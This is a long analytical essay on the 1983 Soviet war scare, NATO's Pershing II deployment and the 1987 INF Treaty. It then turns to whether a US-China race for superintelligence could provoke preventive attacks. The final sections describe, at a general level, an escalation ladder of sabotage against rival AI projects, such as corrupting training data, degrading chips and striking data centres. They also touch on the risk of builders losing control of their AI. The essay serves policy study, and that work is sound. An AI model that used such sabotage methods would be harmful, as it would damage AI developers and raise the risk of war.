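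In an appendix on the new missiles, the CIA reported that the Warsaw Pact saw NATO's improved nuclear forces in Europe as "an additional incentive" to launch a massed strike when it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. These forces included cruise missiles, although the National Security Archive presents the finding as one about the Pershing II. The CIA also reported a reason not to strike first. Soviet planners thought the missiles, which would be based at sites from England to Sicily, would be extremely difficult to destroy before launch.

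The incentive also applied only once Soviet commanders believed that a NATO nuclear strike was imminent, and the study gives several reasons why they would not easily have believed this in peacetime. According to the CIA, Warsaw Pact planners considered an early, massive NATO strike unlikely. They expected NATO to turn to nuclear weapons when it was losing a conventional war, perhaps when Soviet forces broke through its lines along the river Weser, and almost certainly when those forces tried to cross the Rhine.

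NATO's own exercises had encouraged this view. In the early 1960s, NATO's forces simulated using nuclear weapons after one or a few days of fighting. By the late 1970s, they usually fought for about a week first. Warsaw Pact planners still prepared for a massive strike on the first day as their worst case, and rehearsed it as late as 1979, although they had not seen NATO practise it since 1962. In later exercises, they imagined a sudden conventional attack by hundreds of aircraft, many of them able to carry nuclear weapons. The CIA had never detected Warsaw Pact forces simulating a pre-emptive nuclear strike in response to such an attack.

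The Pershing II was therefore most dangerous in a war that had already begun. According to the CIA, Soviet theorists recognised that the better their armies did, the more likely NATO was to use nuclear weapons, and the stronger the Soviet reason to use them first. As Soviet troops approached the Rhine, their commanders would also hold back aircraft and missiles for a nuclear strike just when the troops needed them for conventional fighting. Soviet forces would have been at maximum readiness and their intelligence confused, so a missile that could kill the leadership in eight minutes might have mattered a great deal.

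The study is a limited guide to 1983. The analysts wrote it when many of the missiles were already in place, and it describes military planners better than it describes the Politburo. The CIA also found that most of the Warsaw Pact's misperceptions came from projecting its own doctrine onto NATO, and remarked that the Pact could hardly have faced a tougher nuclear opponent than "its own mirror image". Officers who believed in striking first naturally suspected that NATO did too, and they might have suspected this even if NATO had deployed nothing.

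### How much of the scare came from the missiles?

The Pershing II contributed more to the fear of a decapitating strike than to any other part of the scare. It dominated what Soviet officials said about warning time. According to Miles, Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, said the new American weapons would be a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Mikhail Gorbachev later used almost the same image. But this fear had other sources too, since Soviet planners imagined the Pershing II working together with the MX and the Trident, which NATO's 1979 decision did not cover.

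The missiles made RYaN more urgent, but they did not create it. The KGB gave its officers their new task in early 1981, more than two years before any Pershing II reached Europe. Soviet leaders already knew about NATO's plan to deploy the missiles, so it may have influenced them, but work on the computer model went back to the mid-1970s. In 1983, the KGB used the missiles' flight time to explain why early warning mattered. In September 1984, with the deployment well under way, KGB chairman Viktor Chebrikov was still telling officers "not to miss" a real threat of nuclear attack, almost exactly as Andropov had in 1981, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

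The new missiles' connection with the November alert is even weaker. NATO held Able Archer every autumn and would have held it in 1983 without the 1979 decision. The changes that made the exercise unusual, such as the new message formats and the move through the alert phases, did not depend on the missiles. No Pershing II was in place, so a commander who armed his aircraft on 2 November could not have feared one that was ready to fire. He might have been more suspicious because the missiles were coming, but any nuclear strike he feared that week would have had to come from weapons NATO had possessed for years.

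Other events also gave Moscow reasons to think worse of American intentions. American ships and aircraft had been probing Soviet borders since 1981. In June 1982 Reagan told the British Parliament that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history", and in March 1983 he spoke of an "evil empire". Two weeks later he announced his plan for missile defence. Andropov had already complained of the president's "vulgar speeches" in July 1981.

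On 22 October 1983, eleven days before the Soviet air alert, Reagan decided to invade the Caribbean island of Grenada after a communist-led coup there. Miles writes that many in the East then questioned their assumptions about American restraint. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, asked sarcastically whether the United States would now spread its way of life to the whole world.

In the calculation above, speeches and invasions could raise p, the chance that Moscow gave to an attack. The Pershing II mainly raised R, the harm from waiting too long, although a suspicious planner could also see it as evidence of hostile plans. Each effect made the other worse, because a fast missile matters little to a leader who is sure that nobody will fire it, and harsh words matter less if he would have half an hour to check a warning.

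The Soviet government was also partly responsible for the fear that NATO's missiles caused. NATO would probably not have decided in 1979 to deploy them if the Soviet Union had not begun deploying the SS-20 three years earlier. Moscow also chose to let only a few men authorise retaliation, which made a decapitating strike look more useful than it would have against a less centralised state. Jervis observed that a state that can survive a surprise attack need not act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. Many Soviet missiles could survive such an attack, but Soviet leaders were less sure that they would still be able to use them.

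The missiles were probably a major cause of the fear of decapitation, a contributing cause of the wider fear of war, and at most an indirect cause of the alert during Able Archer. Their share can't be given as a percentage, because the causes worked together. If the missiles had been the main cause of the whole scare, the scare should have grown as they arrived. The CIA thought instead that it began to "wither" in 1984, probably because Moscow realised that the threat was smaller than it had feared, Andropov had died, and new American technology had become a bigger worry. The KGB was still adding staff to RYaN that summer, so the fear may have faded more slowly than the CIA thought, or the programme may have continued after the fear faded.

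### What Moscow did after the missiles arrived

The new missiles led the Soviet Union to deploy more of its own, as the spiral model predicts. Andropov warned the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel in January 1983 that Moscow would respond with additional missiles aimed at West Germany, and he announced the details the day after the Geneva talks collapsed. In 1984 Soviet units brought SS-12 missiles, with a range of about 900 kilometres, into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet missile submarines also began to patrol closer to the American coast, which shortened Washington's warning time much as the Pershing II had shortened Moscow's.

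West Germany had wanted the American missiles for reassurance, and now had more Soviet missiles close to its border. That was a real drawback of the arming track, but it is less clear that the Soviets acted out of fear. Deterrence could also explain their response. Moscow had threatened these steps to stop the American deployment, and its later threats would have been less credible if it had not carried them out. The SS-20 force had also grown quickly before there were any new American missiles to answer, so some of the later Soviet deployments might have happened anyway.

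The spiral would have continued only if Western leaders had also become afraid and armed further. NATO kept to its planned ceiling of 572 missiles. American analysts judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no imminent danger of war, and they attributed most of the new Soviet measures to politics or routine. Jervis's argument about nuclear weapons helps explain this calm. The United States could still retaliate after any Soviet attack, so it did not need to match every Soviet move.

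The calm also depended on a mistake, because most American officials did not believe that Moscow was frightened and so did not worry that it might pre-empt. In Schelling's story, the householder becomes dangerous when he realises that the burglar is frightened enough to shoot. Jervis made a similar point about the 1950s, when both sides' bombers and missiles were so vulnerable that leaders who understood the danger would have felt more pressure to strike first. If American commanders in November 1983 had known how seriously the Soviet air forces were preparing, they might have been more careful not to alarm them, or might have put their own aircraft on alert.

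## Did the missiles and the scare help to bring about the 1987 treaty?

On 8 December 1987, four years after the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished them. Supporters of the dual-track decision see the treaty as proof that the arming track worked. If they are right, NATO had to accept some of the danger that the missiles added in order to get rid of a larger Soviet force.

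### What each side gave up

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, ballistic or cruise, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), which includes an official history, the two governments had three years from June 1988 to destroy the missiles and their launchers. Inspectors could keep visiting the sites for ten years after that. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) gives the number of missiles each side destroyed:

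| | Range above 1,000 km | Range 500–1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and it did not require either side to dismantle its warheads. It lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

NATO never reached its planned total of 572 missiles. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 120 Pershing IIs, including spares, and 309 cruise missiles deployed in Europe in November 1987. NATO had none of these in 1979, so giving them up returned it roughly to its 1979 position. The Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. It also gave up its shorter-range missiles, including 146 in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it had begun stationing them in response to NATO's deployment.

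### A reason for Moscow to trade

Until November 1983, Soviet leaders could hope that West European protesters would stop the new missiles without Soviet concessions. Once the missiles had arrived, only an agreement was likely to remove them. The Soviet walkout from Geneva had failed to halt the deployment, and in January 1985 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed to new talks with George Shultz, the American secretary of state. Gorbachev did not take power until March, so he cannot have been the reason Moscow returned to talks. According to Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, nobody in the Politburo opposed arms talks by then. Its members were especially worried about American missile defence and the Pershings.

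The Soviet General Staff also wanted the Pershing II gone. In 1985 Marshal Akhromeyev and a few colleagues secretly drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton think Akhromeyev meant to remove the West's nuclear weapons from Europe, above all the Pershing II, while keeping the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. The drafters expected Washington to refuse, much as some in the Pentagon had expected Moscow to refuse the zero option. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously and announced it in January 1986.

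Gorbachev repeatedly gave the Pershing II as a reason for the treaty. In an interview on the Gorbachev Foundation's website (2012), he said the Soviet leadership had concluded that deploying its own missiles was a mistake, because it had allowed the United States to install Pershing IIs five minutes from Moscow. Julian Lewis' *Gorbachev's View of the SS20s* reprints a passage from Gorbachev's memoirs saying that the treaty removed "a pistol held to our head".

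He made those statements later, while defending an unequal treaty, but he had said much the same in private. While preparing for a summit, he described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton. On 8 October 1986 he told the Politburo that Moscow would have to make concessions on medium-range missiles. National Review, quoting the German magazine Der Spiegel, reports that at that meeting Gromyko warned against a complete reversal but called the SS-20 deployment "a major error in our European policy".

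This evidence makes it hard to separate the missile's benefit from its danger. If Soviet leaders had believed the American assurance that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, they would have had less to fear in a crisis, but also less reason to give up so much to remove it.

### What Gorbachev changed

The deployment does not explain why the agreement took until 1987, or why Moscow accepted such unequal cuts. Andropov and Chernenko had faced the same missiles and responded by deploying more of their own. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired".

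Even under Gorbachev, the first Soviet offers were modest. In late 1985 Moscow would accept some American cruise missiles in Europe, but wanted as many SS-20 warheads as the United States, Britain and France had on all their comparable systems combined. At his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French weapons. He agreed that neither superpower would keep medium-range missiles in Europe, and that each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere. But he would sign only a package that also limited long-range weapons and Reagan's missile defence plan.

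Gorbachev went to Reykjavik mainly because of the cost of the whole arms race. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* quotes him warning the Politburo that without concessions the country would enter an arms race "beyond our strength". He rejected a cautious negotiating plan prepared by Akhromeyev and two diplomats, and adopted most of the suggestions of his adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev. NATO's missiles were part of the burden that worried him, but the American programme for long-range weapons and missile defence was a larger part.

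On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest allies, had urged this in a memorandum three days earlier. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued mainly that Moscow needed a bold offer to get any agreement at all, because Reagan had less than two years left in office and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him. By then Gorbachev was also less afraid of missile defence, partly because Soviet scientists had told him it would not work.

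That April, Gorbachev gave up the Oka, a new Soviet missile that NATO called the SS-23. Soviet crews had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum of 500, but Shultz insisted on including it. Gorbachev kept Akhromeyev out of the room until he had made the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in the middle of Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to dismiss Sokolov. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 Okas. But the Americans had some grounds for insisting. An internal Soviet paper from that October, which Savranskaya and Blanton cite, put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres, with a modification, and advised against telling Washington.

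The missiles and Gorbachev therefore explain different parts of the treaty. Because NATO had deployed its missiles, Moscow had something to gain from a deal, and even the Soviet military, which hated losing the Oka, supported getting rid of the Pershing II. Gorbachev explains why Moscow gave up so much, accepted such intrusive inspections and stopped waiting for a wider agreement. Without him, the two sides might have settled for equal ceilings. He might still have scrapped some SS-20s to save money if NATO had not deployed its missiles, but NATO would have had much less to offer in return.

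### Did the scare change Reagan?

Reagan's diary suggests he was thinking about Soviet fear soon after Able Archer. On 16 November 1983 he discussed with Shultz how to reach Soviet leaders without going through the bureaucracy. Two days later he called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked", and he and Shultz were planning a small group of experts to help open direct channels. He wanted to reassure Moscow "without being in any way soft on them". The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany the following week.

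In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue with the Soviet Union and spoke of a common interest in avoiding war. Around that time he reportedly asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether their talk of fear was just propaganda. On 14 June he wrote in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to explore this face to face. The National Security Archive says he concluded this after weighing the "stunning array of indicators" in a memorandum from William Casey, but Casey didn't send the memorandum until 19 June. Reagan reportedly found the events it described "really scary".

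Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave a very different account in 1988. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive published in 2025, he recalled that Reagan thought Soviet fear was either a strange paranoia that should not trouble Washington or a pretence, which there was even more reason to ignore. Yet in 2009 McFarlane said that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November 1983, and that the two of them had discussed it several times.

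The 2009 account is hard to believe because Washington learned the extent of the alert so late and because McFarlane had told PFIAB that he remembered nothing of Able Archer from his time in office. McFarlane's 1988 account fits Reagan's diary better than the Archive acknowledges, since Reagan did find the Soviet fear strange. But the diary contradicts McFarlane's claim that Reagan thought it best to ignore the fear, and it is the better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. However, the published November entries do not mention Able Archer, and Reagan could have formed his impression from other events.

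The political scientist Beth Fischer (not the Fischer who wrote the CIA study) argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed course in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. In her view, the events of late 1983, including Able Archer, had convinced him that a nuclear war could start by accident. If she is right, the scare helped to bring about the treaty.

Other historians find the beginnings of the change earlier. *Geneva to Moscow*, a study of the later summits, points to a presidential directive of January 1983 that made negotiation part of American policy. Simon Miles finds that both Reagan and Andropov wanted better relations in the early 1980s and kept up a dialogue behind the scenes, according to Torigian's summary of his book. A later date can also be argued. Kipp (2014), in *From RYaN to Reykjavik*, cites the American diplomat Jack Matlock, who described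 1984 as a year in which Washington prepared to negotiate, and the two sides held no talks on medium-range missiles that year. Savranskaya and Blanton give most weight to Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev from November 1985, when each man discovered that the other really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

Reagan's tone and sense of urgency changed around the end of 1983, but "reversal" is too strong a word, because he kept deploying the missiles and his terms in 1987 were close to those he had offered in 1981. The Soviet alert was at most one of several reasons for the change. Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, before it aired that November, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia, brought him warnings from senior Russians that autumn about the risk of war.

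Torigian adds that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare could have made him seek steadier relations even if Moscow had never come close to attacking. That belief may help to explain why Reagan accepted the treaty's terms when others in his government hesitated. In September 1987, for example, he overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads. Reagan's belief would not explain the terms themselves, since most of the concessions were Soviet.

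### Was the treaty worth the risk?

We can learn little from the peaceful outcome about how dangerous the deployment was. If the deployment had carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, peace would still have been 99 per cent likely. If the chance had been 1 in 10,000, peace would have been only slightly more likely. The outcome therefore hardly helps us choose between the two estimates, although one risk is a hundred times the other. NATO's ministers also could not have known in 1979 that someone like Gorbachev would come to power, so his concessions are weak evidence that the ministers had judged the risk well.

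A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, and that removing the Soviet missiles lowered the chance of one by 1 in 10,000 a year for 30 years. That is about 0.3 per cent in all, or 300,000 expected deaths avoided. Removing the Pershing II does not count as a gain, because without the deployment there would have been none to remove.

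The deployment should be credited only with making the treaty more likely. If it raised the chance of a treaty by 50 percentage points, it prevented 150,000 expected deaths. If it raised the chance by only 10 points, because Gorbachev would probably have made deep cuts anyway, it prevented 30,000. The table subtracts these figures from the deaths that the deployment would have added by raising the risk of war before the treaty.

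| Chance of war added by the deployment | Expected deaths added | Net result if the treaty became 50 points likelier | Net result if it became 10 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 140,000 fewer | 20,000 fewer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 fewer | 70,000 more |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 850,000 more | 970,000 more |

If the missiles added a risk of 1 in 1,000, whether deploying them was worthwhile depends on how much credit they deserve for the treaty, which historians dispute. The deployment was not worth an added risk of 1 in 100 on either view. The evidence from 1983 suggests a lower figure, since the Pershing II mainly made pre-emption more tempting once a war or a grave crisis had begun. But nobody can say how likely such a crisis was, so this calculation cannot show whether NATO chose well. It also leaves out any Soviet attack or blackmail that the missiles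 may have deterred, and the value of reassuring West Germany.

The comparison is also only between NATO's deployment and no deployment. NATO could have deployed the slower cruise missiles without the Pershing II, which is roughly what the 1982 "walk in the woods" compromise would have led to. Such a force would have threatened Soviet leaders less, but it might also have won fewer Soviet concessions, because the Pershing II was the missile Gorbachev most wanted to remove.

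## Could a race for advanced AI make China or the United States fear a decisive blow?

In 1983 Soviet officials feared a specific blow, a Pershing II hitting the command posts in Moscow minutes after launch. Some writers on AI now describe a vaguer threat. They argue that the first country to build very advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, and that its rival might attack to prevent this.

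### From a lead in AI to a reason to attack

The argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. If AGI took over AI research, each generation of systems could help build a better one. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might soon follow.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys what strategists fear from the country that develops superintelligence first. That country might locate its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are often very inaccurate, so the rival would not know how long it had before it lost the ability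 to retaliate. Expecting to be helpless later, it might first sabotage or bomb the data centres where the leader trains and runs its AI.

An attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive AI advantage would be preventive, whereas the worry in November 1983 was a pre-emptive attack. In most AI scenarios, the government considering a strike does not believe it is about to be attacked, and its rival may not be planning an attack.

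A rough calculation shows what such a decision depends on. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance q that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and that this would cost his country L. Attacking the rival's programme removes a share s of that chance, at an expected cost C that includes any retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

s × q × L > C

If q is 20 per cent, L is 100 and s is one half, an attack is worth 10. Covert sabotage with an expected loss of 3 would be worthwhile. A missile strike that carried a 1 in 5 chance of a nuclear war, with a loss of 100, would not, because its expected loss is 20. But if the leader's estimate of q rose to 50 per cent, an attack would be worth 25, and even the missile strike would seem worthwhile. If he thought instead that the rival's lead would harm his country by only 5, through lost markets, neither would be worthwhile.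 The figures are illustrative, but they show why sabotage is more likely than war, and how much depends on what leaders believe about a technology that does not yet exist.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that governments will reason this way and that the result could be stable. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang founded an AI data company. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state does not try to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

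Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation. Spies first read the developers' messages. Saboteurs then secretly damage a model's training, for example by corrupting its data or making its chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missiles against data centres, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the missiles would probably be unnecessary, and they doubt that a state could protect itself. Nobody can now defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still reach it.

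A state would have reason to interfere with a rival's AI project because the project might succeed and threaten that state's independence, or because the builders might lose control of their AI and endanger everyone. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed an American programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the proposal for both reasons. They argue that satellites would easily find the site and that China would not wait quietly for the result. As a precedent, they cite the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

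*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a similar "threat of sabotage" as a possible default between the powers. This sabotage could also escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains, but the threat alone might be enough to make countries avoid provocative projects.

The history of 1983 suggests some weaknesses in this plan. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief could be false. They also note that training runs have unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong, which gives a saboteur cover. This unpredictability also means that an innocent failure could look like sabotage. If a run failed because of a software bug, a government that had heard its rival promise to sabotage dangerous projects would have good reason to blame the rival,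 and it might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack. That would help governments interpret real attacks, but it could also make them more likely to believe in attacks that never happened.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and note that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

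RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Would winning the race make a country safer?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. According to the paper, Americans who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, China understands it too. If the Chinese government expected the United States to neutralise China's nuclear weapons, it would see the American project as a threat to its survival. It might then risk a limited cyber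 or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories, in the hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. The paper calls such an attack "preemptive", but the usual term would be "preventive", because the project would be unfinished.

They allow that a state could race without much danger of war if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could still win. The argument for racing rules out the first condition, and the data centres are probably too big to hide. The third condition requires a close race, which the leader might lose.

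Their conclusion depends on how governments rank the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 10 to each state, racing alone 4, a race between both 2, and restraint while the other races 0. Racing alone is worth only 4 because even the leader risks war and loss of control. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. But if its leaders believe that they can win safely, they might value racing alone at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the other state did, so trust would make no difference. Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with those who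 want to race largely about how dangerous winning would be.

Several RAND studies also find that beliefs matter more than the technology. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash list factors that push states towards preventive war and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It added that an adviser who convinces leaders that AI will change the world may prepare them for it, but may also give them a reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, an expectation that could cause a war even if it were wrong.

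The fear of a decisive blow may well be mistaken. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think that spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Fearon's essay appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND whose contributors disagree about when the danger is greatest. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable by bringing clarity sooner. If she is right, the uncertain years before AGI are the dangerous ones, and slowing down would prolong them.

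### What Chinese officials say about American intentions

Chinese officials complain in public about American hegemony, espionage and unfair competition. They seldom speak of a coming decisive blow.

In September 2026 several American agencies warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese commerce ministry answered that distillation was a normal technique that American firms used too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of technological hegemony in AI and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials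 thus described the fight over chips and models in economic terms, as the leading country's attempt to hold others back.

Two days later the ministry responded to Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, who had called Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), the ministry blamed a "zero-sum, Cold War mentality" that treated economic competition as a threat, and said China had ample means to punish such spying.

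The foreign ministry has come closer to describing an attack. In August 2026 its spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. He said the Americans were placing cyber weapons inside Chinese infrastructure for possible large-scale destruction later. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, adds that China's Ministry of State Security said in October 2025 that it had solid evidence of the operation. Lin was replying to American officials who had just accused Chinese state hackers of targeting American infrastructure.

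None of these complaints concerned sabotage of an AI project. But spying on AI companies is the lowest rung of the ladder that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, and hidden access to infrastructure would be useful on the higher rungs. A Chinese official who read the paper after hearing Ellis could reasonably conclude that Americans had already begun to climb that ladder.

In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, presented an AI tool for finding software flaws and compared it to Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. He said a weapon that could change cyberwarfare "can't remain solely in American hands" (Lepore, 2026, *China develops extremely 'powerful weapon' that has flipped the AI race*). Zhou was selling a product, but he was also describing a race in which each side arms because the other has.

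Prominent Americans have said things about AI that could worry Chinese readers. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the owners of superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over everyone else. President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Such remarks are mostly about domestic politics and investment, but so were many of Reagan's speeches, which Andropov took seriously.

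Public statements are weak evidence of what China's leaders think in private. The best evidence of Soviet fear came from secret speeches, military orders and intelligence directives that outsiders could not read until years later. No comparable Chinese documents about AI have become public.

### How Americans read China's programme

American officials worry about dependence on China at least as much as about defeat. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee found that many American businesses already used them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It described the release of these models as a strategy, backed by state money, to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. The chairmen compared it to the spread of Huawei's telephone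 equipment, which American carriers later removed at great public expense.

The committee also interpreted Chinese AI in military terms, and an annex covers Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese AI companies, and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. Yet the committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. Americans can therefore see the Chinese programme as dangerous but take some comfort in seeing it as derivative, which Soviet analysts could not do with the MX or the Pershing II.

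By most accounts, China trails the United States in AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might soon trail their competitors by up to nine months, because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and the American campaign against distillation. A nine-month gap is an inconvenience if AI improves at a steady pace, but it would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly, since the leader might then pull away before the follower could catch up. An American policy that widens the gap could therefore make Washington feel safer while giving Beijing a stronger motive for sabotage.

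### Does either government expect a decisive advantage?

The behaviour of both governments suggests that neither is acting consistently on the belief that the winner of an AI race would rule the world. Rendall and colleagues find nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that held this belief would be unlikely to let its rival buy the tools to win. The loosening could also reflect quarrels within the administration, or lobbying by Nvidia, so it is better evidence of an inconsistent policy than of what any one official believes.

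Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They write that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from an alarming rival. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to constraints on Chinese industry and partly to Beijing's policy.

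There is some evidence the other way. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and that Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Beliefs can also change faster than arsenals. NATO took four years to bring the Pershing II to Europe, and Soviet leaders had that time to think about it. One striking demonstration of AI could make leaders who see superintelligence as science fiction start to fear it within weeks.

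### How the AI race differs from 1983

Few writers have used the war scare to think about AI. They more often compare AI with the Manhattan Project, mutual assured destruction or the Cuban missile crisis. The clearest exception is the American entrepreneur Steve Blank, whose *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (2021) presents RYaN and Able Archer as a warning to the Pentagon about AI in its prediction systems. Just Security's *The 1983 “War Scare” and its Relevance for Strategic Competition Today* draws lessons from the scare for crises with Russia and China more generally.

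The comparison is worth making, mainly because it shows where the analogy fails.

| | Europe in 1983 | A US–China AI race |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning time** | About eight minutes for a Pershing II, by Soviet calculations | Probably months or years while a lead grows, though perhaps far less if AI speeds up its own development |
| **Visibility** | NATO published the number of missiles, but their true range was secret | Satellites can see data centres but not what the models inside them can do |
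| **Developers** | Governments ordered, owned and commanded the missiles | Private companies build the leading models and sell access to them |
| **Other uses** | None | The same models write software, do research and run businesses |
| **Moment of attack** | A launch, which satellites and radars could detect | Often none: a company can finish training a powerful model without any outward sign |

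The slower pace is reassuring. A leader who hears that a rival has made a breakthrough can ask his experts, send a diplomat or wait a week. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who had to judge a false missile alarm within minutes, could do none of that. But fear of hidden AI progress has no natural end. The Soviet air alert of November 1983 was due to end with Able Archer, whereas a government that fears a rival's secret AI programme has no date after which it can conclude that the programme was harmless.

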